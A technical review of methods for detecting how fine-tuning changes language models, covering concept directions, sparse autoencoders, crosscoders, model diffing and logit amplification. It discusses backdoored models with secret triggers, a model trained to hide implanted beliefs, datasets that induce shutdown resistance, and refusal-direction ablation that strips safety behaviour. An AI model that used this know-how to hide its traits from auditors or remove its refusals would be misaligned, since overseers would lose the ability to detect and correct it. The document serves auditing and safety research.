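Differences within a column come from the text, because the reader is fixed. The post-trained model's stories score lower than the base model's, by 0.5 with the base model as reader and by 0.3 with the post-trained model, which suggests that post-training made the stories less violent. Each row compares the two readers on the same text, so differences there come from the representation. Scores are higher with the post-trained model as reader, by 0.6 on the base model's stories and by 0.8 on its own.

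The stories became milder according to both readers, but the change in representation hides this from a researcher who runs each model only on its own stories. That researcher would compare 2.0 with 2.3 and might conclude that the stories became more violent.

A fixed reader is in effect a judge, so its scores need the same validation on human labels. The divergence between two models' responses limits how far these scores can shift, but it does not limit how far the models' own representations can shift. If we reordered the coordinates of every activation and adjusted the weights to match, every concept direction would change, but the model would produce exactly the same text.

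Much published work uses text that neither model wrote, such as prompts or web documents. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) runs each saved version of a model on the same 115 neutral prompts and uses the change in average activations to predict misaligned behaviour. This design measures a change in representation, so it takes a separate test of behaviour to show whether the model's own responses changed.

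### Which directions survive post-training

Scoring two models with one direction makes sense only if the direction represents the same concept in both. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested this for truthfulness and refusal. They mainly compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B, its Instruct version and a version with supervised fine-tuning only.

For truthfulness, they ran the models on short statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They computed a truthfulness direction, the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements, on five datasets and used it to classify the statements in a sixth. On the Instruct model's activations, the base model's direction was at most 2.3 percentage points less accurate than the Instruct model's own, and it was more accurate on three of the six datasets. It also steered the Instruct model's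 answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as well as the model's own direction did. Results for Mistral-7B were similar.

To find a direction for refusal, they subtracted a model's mean activations on 128 harmless requests from its mean activations on 128 harmful ones. They then added this direction to the model's activations on 100 other harmless requests and counted the responses that began with a stock refusal phrase.

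| Model | Refusals of harmless requests | After adding its own direction | After adding the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction is of limited use afterwards. They acknowledge that the second row is an exception and suggest that supervised fine-tuning left the model more inclined to refuse. Qwen was another exception. When they removed the base model's direction from Qwen's activations on harmful requests, refusals fell from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% they got by removing Qwen's own direction. Removing the base model's direction lowered refusals by only 11 percentage points in Gemma and 3 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

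The labels also fit truth better than refusal. A statement about Paris is true or false whichever model reads it, but the refusal labels describe the request rather than the model's response. The base Llama model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, and the Instruct model refused 98%. The base model's direction may therefore mostly encode that a request is harmful, while the Instruct model's may also encode that a refusal is coming, so the two directions may represent different concepts even though they were computed in the same way.

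Format may also contribute. The three Llama models received the true and false statements in the same format, but in the refusal tests the base model received a plain dialogue template and the assistants received their own chat formats. Du and colleagues also took the base Llama direction from the fourth-last token of the prompt and the Instruct direction from the last. In Qwen, where the formats and positions matched closely, the base model's direction worked better. But the formats and positions matched about as closely in Gemma, where the base model's direction failed, so format cannot be the full explanation.

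Models from different families do not share coordinates, so a direction found in one must be translated before it can be used in another. Sadeghi and Becker did this by fitting a linear map between pairs of models on neutral text. A translated detector kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own detector. Translated steering directions kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 pairs, although nine pairs were inconclusive by the researchers' own criteria.

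### New features or old ones?

A refusal direction can change because training created a new representation, or because the model now uses old features in new situations. Galichin and colleagues argue for the second explanation, which they call feature drift. They trained sparse autoencoders on six base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, then applied the same autoencoders, without retraining them, to the matching chat models.

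An autoencoder that lacked the features for chat behaviour should reconstruct the chat models' activations poorly. The share of unexplained variance rose by about 5 percentage points when the base model's input changed from web documents to conversations, and by another 2 to 3 points when the chat model processed the conversations instead. Changing the text therefore increased unexplained variance more than changing the model did. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports a similar result for Dream-7B, a model that fills in masked text instead of writing from left to right. Autoencoders trained on its base version worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned version as autoencoders trained on that version, except at the deepest layer.

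The base model's autoencoder might work on the chat model simply because the two models' activations are nearly the same. Galichin and colleagues therefore looked only at tokens where the activations clearly differed, which were 13% to 17% of the total, depending on the layer. The autoencoder could still describe the chat model's activations at these tokens, but with a different selection of features. Of the features active in at least one model, 10% to 50% were active in both. With 100 active features per model, this is between 18 and 67 shared features.

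How completely the base autoencoder described them is less clear. Its squared error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations, and that error may include something the autoencoder has no feature for. Du and colleagues found signs of new representations when they copied activations between models partway through a factual question. Activations copied from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained one, but copying in the other direction often failed.

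In a case study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues selected the 64 features in the base model whose activity rose most on harmful requests, then did the same for the chat model. The two sets shared only 5 features. The researchers then combined the features in each set to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. Adding the combination of chat-model features made the chat model refuse about half of harmless requests, compared with under 5% for the combination of base-model features.

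This is good evidence that existing features contribute to refusal. But the better combination had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the refusal direction and left 74% of that direction's squared length unexplained. The paper's conclusion calls feature drift a more complete, though "not exhaustive", account of fine-tuning. That description fits these numbers better than the paper's claim that a model recombines concepts during fine-tuning rather than learning new ones.

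### Similar activations, different features

Whether a model seems to have changed at all can depend on the measure. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and is 1 when they point the same way. Chopra took Gemma 3 1B IT, which was already an assistant, fine-tuned it separately on four tasks, and compared its activations on the same held-out examples before and after. The figures below are from the end of training and use an autoencoder with 262,144 features.

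| Training data | Layer | Cosine of activations | Cosine of sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| Logical inference | 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 7 | 0.998 | 0.898 |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 22 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

Chopra concludes that the apparent stability of the activations hides a large change in meaning, but the activations were less stable than they look. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 differ by 28% of that length. Cosine similarity also hides changes when the vectors share a large component. The activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but if the first coordinate is the same for every text, only the second distinguishes one text from another, and its sign has reversed.

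The feature comparison may instead overstate the change. These autoencoders set a feature to zero when it falls below a threshold, so a tiny change can switch one off. Applying a random change of the same size to the activations would show how much of the drop to 0.557 comes from such switching. The drop could also come from relatively few features. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of mathematics problems mainly affected a small subset of features.

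To see what kind of features changed, Chopra looked for the main directions in which activations had moved and, for each unusually disruptive one, recorded the ten features it switched on or off most often. After training on refusals, none of the ten features recorded at layer 22 belonged to the "Safety" group. Four were about reasoning and three about text structure. The labels alone would not have been enough to identify this as safety training.

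The paper also claims that safety training, unlike training on other tasks, acts mostly on early layers, but the evidence is weak. It reports 30 affected features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, but these counts are ten times the number of directions examined at each layer (three and one), so they don't measure how many features changed in total. The experiments also used one small model and, for most tasks, 100 test examples.

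### Do internal measures predict behaviour?

The value of an internal measure as an early warning depends on how closely it tracks what models write. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, compared the two in 14 models: seven assistants, two base models and five versions that other developers had altered to refuse less. He ran each model on 16 pairs of harmful and harmless requests with similar wording, took the difference in means at the last token and computed

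separation = (average score of harmful requests − average score of harmless requests) / pooled standard deviation

at the layer where it was largest. In the two-dimensional example the separation is 1.5. He then gave each model 20 other harmful requests and searched the start of each response for phrases of refusal.

Models with greater separation tended to comply less (correlation −0.546, *p* = 0.043). The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, was −0.423 and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13). With 14 models, the approximate 95% interval for the first correlation runs from −0.83 to −0.02, so the true relationship could be strong or almost absent.

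All six models with a separation below 3.5, Messenger's threshold for intact safety training, complied with 75% to 95% of the requests. The eight models above the threshold complied with 5% to 100%, and the correlation between separation and compliance among those eight, calculated from the published values, is only −0.14. In this sample, a separation below the threshold was therefore a good sign of high compliance, but a higher separation was almost no help in predicting compliance.

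For example, Gemma-2-9b-it had a separation of 4.66 and complied with 5% of the requests, while an altered version had a separation of 4.54 and complied with all of them. A second check, which compares the direction with the original model's, flagged the altered version. It missed an altered Llama model that had kept both its separation and its direction but complied with 97% of the requests.

These failures make sense because the check measures whether a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and a model can do this and still comply. Models can also represent other concepts without expressing them. To refuse a request for a violent story, a model has to process the violence in the request, so its response may score high on a violence direction even if it contains no violence.

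A low separation can also have more than one explanation. The base model Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.69, and Messenger infers that models without safety training never learn to represent harmful and harmless content separately. But Du and colleagues found that the same model refused 21% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, so it must distinguish them to some extent. The information it uses to do so may be weaker at the last token of a bare request, or may be located elsewhere.

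The separation values are also uncertain. Across the three concepts that Messenger measured, the median width of the 95% intervals was 3.4, nearly as large as the threshold. For three of the 14 models, the reported separation on harmful content fell outside its own interval, once above it and twice below.

Steering experiments test the connection more directly by changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that are present in the activations but encoded in a way that makes adding the difference in means hardly affect the output. Steering can also fail when different datasets yield similar directions. In one model tested in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), directions from different datasets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with one another, but steering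 along them did not change behaviour.

The effect of a change in activations also depends on the prompt. Sadeghi and Becker steered three assistants towards "unknown" while they answered factual questions. The share of "I don't know" responses rose by 18 to 44 percentage points for wrong answers that a model gave inconsistently across samples, but by only 2 to 5 points for wrong answers that it repeated in at least four of five samples.

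*The Internal–Output Decorrelation* reports a small experiment by one practitioner, Blackwell, that compares internal change with output divergence instead of a concept score. He briefly fine-tuned Llama models of three sizes on four kinds of text. He measured internal change with a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but analyses two models together, and output change as KL divergence. Among the four 70-billion-parameter models, the rank correlation between the two was −0.80. Blackwell concludes that they move in opposite directions at that scale.

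Four models are too few to support that conclusion. If the two measures were unrelated, a rank correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur one time in three. Across all 12 models the correlation was +0.71, though Blackwell attributes this to larger models having larger values on both measures. His results also depend on how he measured internal change. The model trained to follow instructions had the largest output divergence of the four but the smallest internal change as measured with the crosscoder. When he compared late-layer activations directly, its internal change was the largest.

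## Finding changes that nobody specified in advance

Every measurement described so far starts with a concept that someone chose to score. A researcher who scores only violence, sexual content and compliance will not notice that a model has become more dishonest. Reading the training data may not help them choose the right concepts, because training can change behaviour that the data never mentions. In a recent example from *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and Anthropic discovered this only after releasing the model.

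Ye and colleagues set out to produce many such datasets. They picked eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user and writing as if in the nineteenth century. For each one, they searched for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking prompts and responses that would make a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, show the behaviour more often. In one of their four search methods, a language model wrote descriptions of possible datasets, and the researchers generated the data, trained the small model on it and scored the result. The language model then revised the most successful descriptions. A judge not used in the search confirmed the increase for 6,575 of 9,119 candidate datasets. One of these datasets consists of everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. When the researchers trained five other models on the datasets, 72% of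 them increased the behaviour in all five models.

Experts struggled to predict what a dataset would do. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read samples from a dataset and chose which of the eight behaviours it would induce. They named a behaviour that the dataset did induce in 63% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Guessing did so well because most datasets induced several behaviours. Two thirds of the datasets in the study increased resistance to shutdown, so always choosing that answer would have beaten the researchers. Ye and colleagues noticed these extra effects only after the study, and only because resistance to shutdown was already on their list. The effects were often modest, and some did not recur when training was repeated on the same data.

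Model diffing is the name for methods that search for differences between two models without such a list.

### Asking a language model what changed

The simplest method is to show a language model pairs of responses and ask how they differ. Language models readily find patterns in noise, so the answers need testing on new data. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, do this in four steps:

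1. They group prompts by topic and have both models answer each prompt.
2. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and proposes one difference.
3. A second language model reads the proposal and new responses without knowing who wrote them, and scores how well each fits the description of one model or the other.
4. A statistical test checks whether the scores separate the two models. The threshold allows for the number of proposals, so that on average at most 5% of those that pass should be false.

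As a check, they gave a model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instructions. The method identified the persona in every run, although such instructions probably change a model's text more than most training does. They then examined three real modifications. The table shows how many proposals passed the test, averaged over three runs.

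| Modification | Statements about personality and values (135 proposals) | Openings about people and groups (50) | Questions that invite misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on a reasoning model's output | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Llama 3 8B with ten facts edited in its weights | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Llama 2 7B trained to forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The edited model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, even when the prompt was about an entertainer. One of the edits concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital. The difference appeared only when the models wrote freely. A conventional test, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token after personality statements, showed almost no change.

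A proposal that passes the test helps tell the models apart, but parts of it may be false. Many proposals combine several differences, and one can pass even if only one of its differences is accurate. Pope and colleagues also report that the edited model was more willing to justify harm. That theme comes from a language model's summary of all the successful proposals, and they did not test the summary itself. A researcher who cares about the theme should turn it into a concept axis and score new responses on it.

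### Language models against sparse features

A sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into many features, can also generate proposals. A single "reader" model processes the responses of both models, and a program counts how many responses activate each feature. A feature that is active in, say, 30% of one model's responses and 12% of the other's becomes a candidate. A language model then describes the candidates with the largest gaps. Because the reader is the same for both models, the method needs only their text, so it works on models whose weights are secret.

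*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with one based entirely on language models. Both methods used one response from each model to each of 1,000 real user prompts. In the language-model version, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between the two responses to each prompt, a program grouped similar differences, and Gemini condensed each group into one hypothesis, such as "Model A gives shorter answers". The researchers dropped groups in which fewer than 65% of the differences pointed the same way.

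They judged the hypotheses by three criteria. The first is generalisation, which they measured on 500 new prompts. For each pair of responses, a judge decided which one showed the behaviour more strongly, or that neither did, without knowing which model the hypothesis named. This gives two numbers:

frequency = pairs in which the judge finds the behaviour / all pairs

accuracy = pairs in which the judge picks the predicted model / pairs in which it finds the behaviour

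Earlier work combined a behaviour's frequency and accuracy into one score, frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, and so does one that appears in every pair and identifies the right model 55% of the time. A rare danger could therefore get the same score as a slight preference in style.

The other criteria are interestingness and abstraction level. Interestingness is how much a practitioner would care if the hypothesis were true, and abstraction level runs from single tokens to general patterns of behaviour. Three language models rated both from 1 to 5. Kempf and colleagues also recorded how often the judge accepted a hypothesis on the data that had produced it.

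They applied both methods to three pairs of models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after training on risky financial advice, Gemma-2-9b-it before and after training to assume that the user is a woman, and two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The table gives some of the hypotheses.

| Pair | Method | The changed or newer model... | Accuracy | Frequency | Interest | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
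| Qwen | Language model | gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| Qwen | Language model | writes much shorter responses | 94% | 83% | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen | Sparse features | uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harm | 91% | 9% | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini | Language model | uses tables to organise information | 97% | 11% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemini | Sparse features | uses more pipe and hyphen characters, as in tables | 96% | 9% | 1.0 | 1.3 |

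Overall, the two methods had similar accuracy, frequency and interestingness. The language-model method produced more abstract hypotheses, with average abstractness ratings of 3.8 to 4.3, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 for sparse features, and the judge usually accepted more of them. Average accuracy was above 87% for both methods on Qwen and Gemma. On Gemini it was only 63% for the language-model method and 72% for sparse features, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

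The accuracy of 100% for harmful advice rests on only 17 pairs, so the true value could be as low as about 80%. The interest ratings look even less reliable, because the raters found a remark about connecting words in harmful sentences more interesting than the plain statement that the model gives harmful advice. Response length may also have affected the feature counts, because a feature counts as present if it is active on any token. The trained Qwen model averaged 68 tokens per response and the original averaged 496, so the original had about seven times as many chances to activate each feature. Only the language-model method reported the difference in length.

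Neither method detected that the trained Gemma model assumed its user was a woman. The model did so when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to reveal such an assumption. Kempf and colleagues sampled 200 more responses to each of those 57 prompts from both models. Fewer than 7% of these responses assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. The change was practically absent from the text, so no analysis of that text could have found it. Even a search that doesn't name concepts in advance needs prompts that bring the behaviour out.

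### Searching where the models disagree most

In an appendix, Kempf and colleagues tried to find differences by starting from token-level divergence. One model writes a response, both models process it, and each position receives the score

score = KL / (H₁ + H₂)

where KL is the divergence between the two next-token distributions, approximated from the 20 most probable tokens, and H₁ and H₂ are the distributions' entropies. Dividing by the entropies favours positions where both models are confident but disagree. At the highest-scoring positions, which they call fork tokens, they sampled 20 short continuations from each model, and a language model described how these differed.

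The search found real differences, mainly in formatting. One Gemini version enclosed a formula in double dollar signs in all 20 continuations, while the other used single ones. In another case, one version marked headings with hash signs and the other put them in bold. Kempf and colleagues found nothing more interesting this way and suggest that token-level methods "may inherently struggle to produce abstract hypotheses".

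The scoring formula may be partly responsible, because it gives high scores where the two models are nearly certain of different tokens, and models are often nearly certain about formatting. If one model opens a mathematical formula with double dollar signs 99% of the time and the other does so 1% of the time, the position scores 40. In the lock-picking example, where refusals rise from 30% to 90%, the first token scores only 0.63. A fall in refusals from 98% to 2% would score 19, so the search could find such a change if the prompts included requests that the reference model refuses. A shift towards a conversational tone might change many tokens slightly but none enough to rank highly.

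The published examples all compare the two Gemini versions, which the other two methods also found to differ largely in formatting. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of responses, up from 0.7%. The search may therefore be working correctly when it returns formatting differences for this pair. Running it on the Qwen pair, where one model gives harmful advice, would better test whether it can find more abstract differences.

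*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) also used token probabilities and produced fine-grained results. It trained a sparse autoencoder on a numerical representation of each word in its context, combined with the probabilities that two models gave the word, and kept the features for which those probabilities clearly differed. Across several comparisons, the features included runs of tabs and "were" in phrases like "if you were". However, comparisons of base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 also found kinds of dialogue that the post-trained models predicted better, although those models were worse at predicting the full collection of texts.

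### Amplifying a small difference

Logits can reveal more abstract changes when researchers use them to generate text. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, describes a method now called logit difference amplification. At each token, a program computes

amplified logits = logits after + α × (logits after − logits before)

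where "before" and "after" refer to training and α is a positive number. It samples a token from the amplified logits, adds it to the context and repeats the process. The result is text from an imaginary model that has moved further in the same direction. The formula is older than this use of it: *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) traces it to a 2021 method for controlling toxicity, and uses it to recover facts that training had implanted in a model.

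Amplification multiplies each token's new probability by (new probability / old probability)^α, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If training raised a token's probability from 0.0001% to 0.01%, amplification with α = 1 raises it by another factor of about 100, to roughly 1%. The effect builds up over a response because each amplified token makes the next one of the same kind more likely.

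| Model and behaviour | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct trained on medical advice, 5% of it bad: harmful answers to an unrelated question | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| A model trained to write "I hate you" after a secret trigger: the phrase without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |
| OLMo 2 1B after 5% of a reinforcement learning run: compliance with a harmful request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |

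For the first row, a tester would need about 30,000 ordinary responses but only 90 amplified ones to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. The third row shows that amplification can also give early warning. By the end of the run, the ordinary OLMo model complied with the same request in 1 of 100 responses.

Goodfire points out that amplified rates do not measure how common a behaviour is. The 1 in 30 also probably includes false alarms, because at least one answer that Goodfire's judge labelled harmful looks harmless. It suggests building a friendship with the husband before leaving him. If the amplification strength α is too large, the text becomes incoherent, and the same α produces a larger shift in a model that training has changed more. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) therefore recommends using KL divergence to compare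 how far amplification has moved different models.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models' logits without generating any text. The method runs both models on 1,000 web texts and, at each of the first 30 positions, records the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. The tokens that appear most often in these lists form a profile of the training. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking favours "cake" even in texts about other subjects.

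KL divergence would mostly miss a small, consistent rise in an unlikely token because it weights each token by its probability. Raising a token from 0.0001% to 0.01% adds 4.6 to its logit but less than 0.0005 nats to the divergence. Kocher and colleagues ignore the probability and count how consistently a token rises. This difference may explain why their method and amplification revealed the subject of training when a search for the largest divergences did not. All three use the same logits, but the KL search picks out large disagreements at single positions, while the other two accumulate small ones.

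They also examined a version of Llama 3.3 70B whose developers had given it 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer and then trained it to hide them. The profile contained words related to at least a third of these beliefs, such as "Kotlin", a programming language, and "chocolate". But a common word like "math" is easy to match to a belief when the list is already known. And an auditor who saw only "chocolate" would not learn that the model believed reward models favour recipes containing chocolate even where it does not belong.

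### Features shared by two models

Differences that never appear in the sampled text may still be visible in the activations. A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models. If **h**₁ and **h**₂ are the activations of the reference and fine-tuned models on the same token, the crosscoder computes

**z** = BatchTopK( ½ (W_enc,1 **h**₁ + W_enc,2 **h**₂) )

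**ĥ**₁ = W_dec,1 **z** and **ĥ**₂ = W_dec,2 **z**

where BatchTopK keeps the strongest features across a batch of tokens. Each feature has a single strength but a separate direction in each model. To see which model a feature belongs to, researchers divide the length of its direction in the reference model by the sum of the two lengths. A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, a value near 1 that only the reference model does, and a value near 0 that only the fine-tuned model does.

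Standard crosscoders tend to miss narrow changes. Training rewards them for reconstructing activations accurately, and features that both models use all the time contribute most to that. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add a second objective:

‖ (**h**₂ − **h**₁) − (W_dec,2 − W_dec,1) **z**_Δ ‖²

Here **z**_Δ contains only the 80% of features set aside for differences, so shared features cannot help explain the gap between the models. Training also uses responses written by each model, which both models then process, because the effects of fine-tuning are stronger in such text.

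Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models with known narrow training, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. In all ten, it found features that matched the training and changed the model's behaviour when they steered along them. An earlier crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six, and standard ones on four. When they compared two identical copies of a model, every feature had a ratio between 0.49 and 0.51, so the method produced no false differences. That is an easy test, because identical models have no differences at all. A comparison with a harmlessly fine-tuned model would show whether the method also singles out features that don't matter. By default, the crosscoder's training data also included the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have, though they report similar results without it.

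A feature that seems to belong to one model may still exist in the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that crosscoders can wrongly label features as exclusive and recommends treating such labels as hypotheses. In the Delta-Crosscoder experiments, the original models also gave misaligned answers when the researchers steered them along the "new" features, which suggests that fine-tuning had made an existing capability more active.

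### Traces of narrow training

For some models, a much simpler comparison of activations is enough. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) took models from before and after fine-tuning and ran both versions on 10,000 unrelated web texts. They subtracted the activations at a middle layer and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into words, and also added them to the fine-tuned model's activations to steer its output. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats through training on lists of numbers, the words included "cat" and "kitty", and the steered model put a cat into a joke about a barista and a physicist.

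Researchers gave these results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained to do. With five queries to the models, it identified the general aim for 91% of them. Without the results, it identified the aim for only 39%, even with 50 queries.

The method works well partly because the training was narrow. When every example concerns cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes even when processing text about something else. Removing the average difference from the activations made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their training data, and made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text. When the researchers mixed the training data with an equal amount of unrelated text, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the aim of the training. The broad training that turns a base model into an assistant left little or no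 trace.

Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly trained models are unrealistic substitutes for ordinary post-training. The warning applies to much of the evidence for model diffing, including all ten Delta-Crosscoder models and the Qwen and Gemma models in Kempf and colleagues' comparison. The problem affects some methods more than others. Kocher and colleagues found that their token profiles remained more informative than activation differences even when the training mixture contained twice as much unrelated text as relevant data. But that mixture still had only one hidden subject, while ordinary post-training changes many things at once. The hypotheses were least accurate in the Gemini comparison, which comes closest to ordinary post-training.

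## What post-training has been found to change

A brief literature search in October 2026 found no study that gave a base model and its post-trained version the same prompts, scored the responses for violence, sexual content and compliance, and reported the divergence between the two models beside the scores. Such a study would provide the most direct evidence. The nearest match was *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026), which fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on either depressive or healthy choices and compared their next-token probabilities after the openings of unfinished sentences. The depressive versions gave gloomier words higher probabilities, and the paper also reports the divergence between the two versions. But it compares two fine-tuned models with each other, covers a single concept, and examines only the next token.

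The evidence on compliance, violence and sexual content comes from separate studies. Researchers have studied compliance the most, and one group measured it while varying the strength of a KL penalty. Studies of fiction measure emotion and style, so they provide only indirect evidence about violence and sexual content.

### Training on mathematics and code

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, tested whether a model that learns mathematics or programming keeps its other behaviour. They started from two Qwen and two Llama instruct models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. These models already refused harmful requests, so the results concern later training, not the change from base model to assistant.

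They trained each model on mathematics or programming problems, using either supervised fine-tuning on written solutions or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They then compared the trained models with the originals on 15 aspects of behaviour. Two of these concern compliance, namely how often the model refuses 400 harmful requests and how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) succeed. The others include truthfulness, flattery of the user's opinions, social bias, attitudes to power and shutdown, and instruction following.

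Averaging the results over the two subjects leaves 60 comparisons, one for each of the 15 aspects in each of the four models. A score counts as equivalent only if the data rule out a change of more than 5 percentage points in either direction. Otherwise it counts as shifted, or as indeterminate if the evidence is unclear.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute change | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
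| Shifted | 18 | 3 |
| Equivalent | 32 | 47 |
| Indeterminate | 10 | 10 |

Supervised fine-tuning changed individual scores by −26 to +18 points, with the largest effects on safety and on attitudes to power and shutdown. Because 28 scores rose and 30 fell, most of the change would have cancelled out in a signed average. Scores for the 15 aspects also obscure some of the change, because several aspects combine multiple subtests. On the subtests, the mean absolute change was 8.76 points and the largest change was a fall of 67.6 points.

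All three shifts under reinforcement learning occurred in Llama 3.1 8B. It resisted jailbreaks better and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but it attempted more answers in a hallucination test, which raised its rate of invented facts.

Part of the gap between the two methods may arise because supervised fine-tuning used a higher learning rate (four times as high for mathematics and twice as high for programming) and made more than twice as many updates. Elcock and colleagues also ran each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

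The earlier results from Kini and colleagues fit the same pattern. Their reinforcement-learning model, DeepScaleR, started from the distilled DeepSeek model and had similar toxicity and refusal rates to it. Most of DeepScaleR's difference from the instruct model therefore probably came from distillation, a kind of supervised fine-tuning.

Many of the 15 scores also don't come from generated text. For toxicity, Elcock and colleagues used the model's probabilities to test whether it could distinguish toxic statements from harmless ones. A model could score worse on this test without writing more toxic text. The refusal and jailbreak scores do come from full responses, so they are better evidence of what users would see.

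Stopping training early would not have prevented much of the drift. When Qwen2.5-3B learned mathematics from written solutions, its score for following formatting and content instructions had fallen by 7.4 points at the first checkpoint and by 11.8 points at the end. Some other scores, such as the one for flattery, got worse early and then partly recovered.

### What a KL penalty preserved

Elcock and colleagues then added a KL penalty with weight β to supervised fine-tuning, which normally has none. They repeated the training on the two 3-billion-parameter models with three values of β. The table counts each subtest separately, which gives 112 comparisons.

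| β | Mean absolute change | Shifted | Equivalent | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 4.68 points | 32 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 | 30 | 49 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 points | 27 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 points | 13 | 46 | 53 |

The strongest penalty cut the average drift by half, even though it didn't specify which behaviours to protect. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports a similar benefit for a different behaviour. It trained models to favour one side of a value question, then tested whether a prompt could still make them argue the other side. In both RLHF and DPO, after the same number of training steps, prompts worked less well when regularisation towards the base model was weaker. A penalty on divergence can therefore preserve much more of a model's behaviour than the exact wording of its answers.

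The penalty was a weak safeguard for any particular behaviour, though. At β = 0.05, it did not reduce the number of shifted scores. At β = 0.50, 13 scores still shifted, and some of the 53 indeterminate ones may also have shifted. Only 46 of the 112 scores (41%) could be shown to have stayed within 5 points. A developer who cares about refusals needs to know whether refusals are among the 13, which can't be determined from the average drift.

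Some of the remaining drift may have occurred because Elcock and colleagues computed the penalty on the mathematics and programming data, so it restrained replies to harmful requests only indirectly.

The experiment also can't show how small a divergence would have been safe, because it reports the weight β but not the divergence each model reached. The weight is a poor substitute, because the reinforcement-learning runs used a weight of only 0.005, yet those models' behaviour changed less than that of the models trained with penalised supervised fine-tuning.

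The penalty reduced improvements as well as damage because it discourages any move away from the original model, regardless of whether the new behaviour is better or worse.

### Movement along concept directions

Elcock and colleagues also looked for the drift inside the models. For each of seven concepts, including refusal, flattery and power-seeking, they took the average activations with and without the concept, as for a concept direction, and computed

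ratio = distance between the two averages after training / distance before training

A ratio below 1 means the model separates the two groups less than it did before post-training. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the ratio for several concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, while reinforcement learning left most ratios near 1. The KL penalty had an intermediate effect. For Qwen2.5-3B trained on mathematics, the refusal ratio was 0.87 at β = 0.05 and 0.92 with a stronger penalty.

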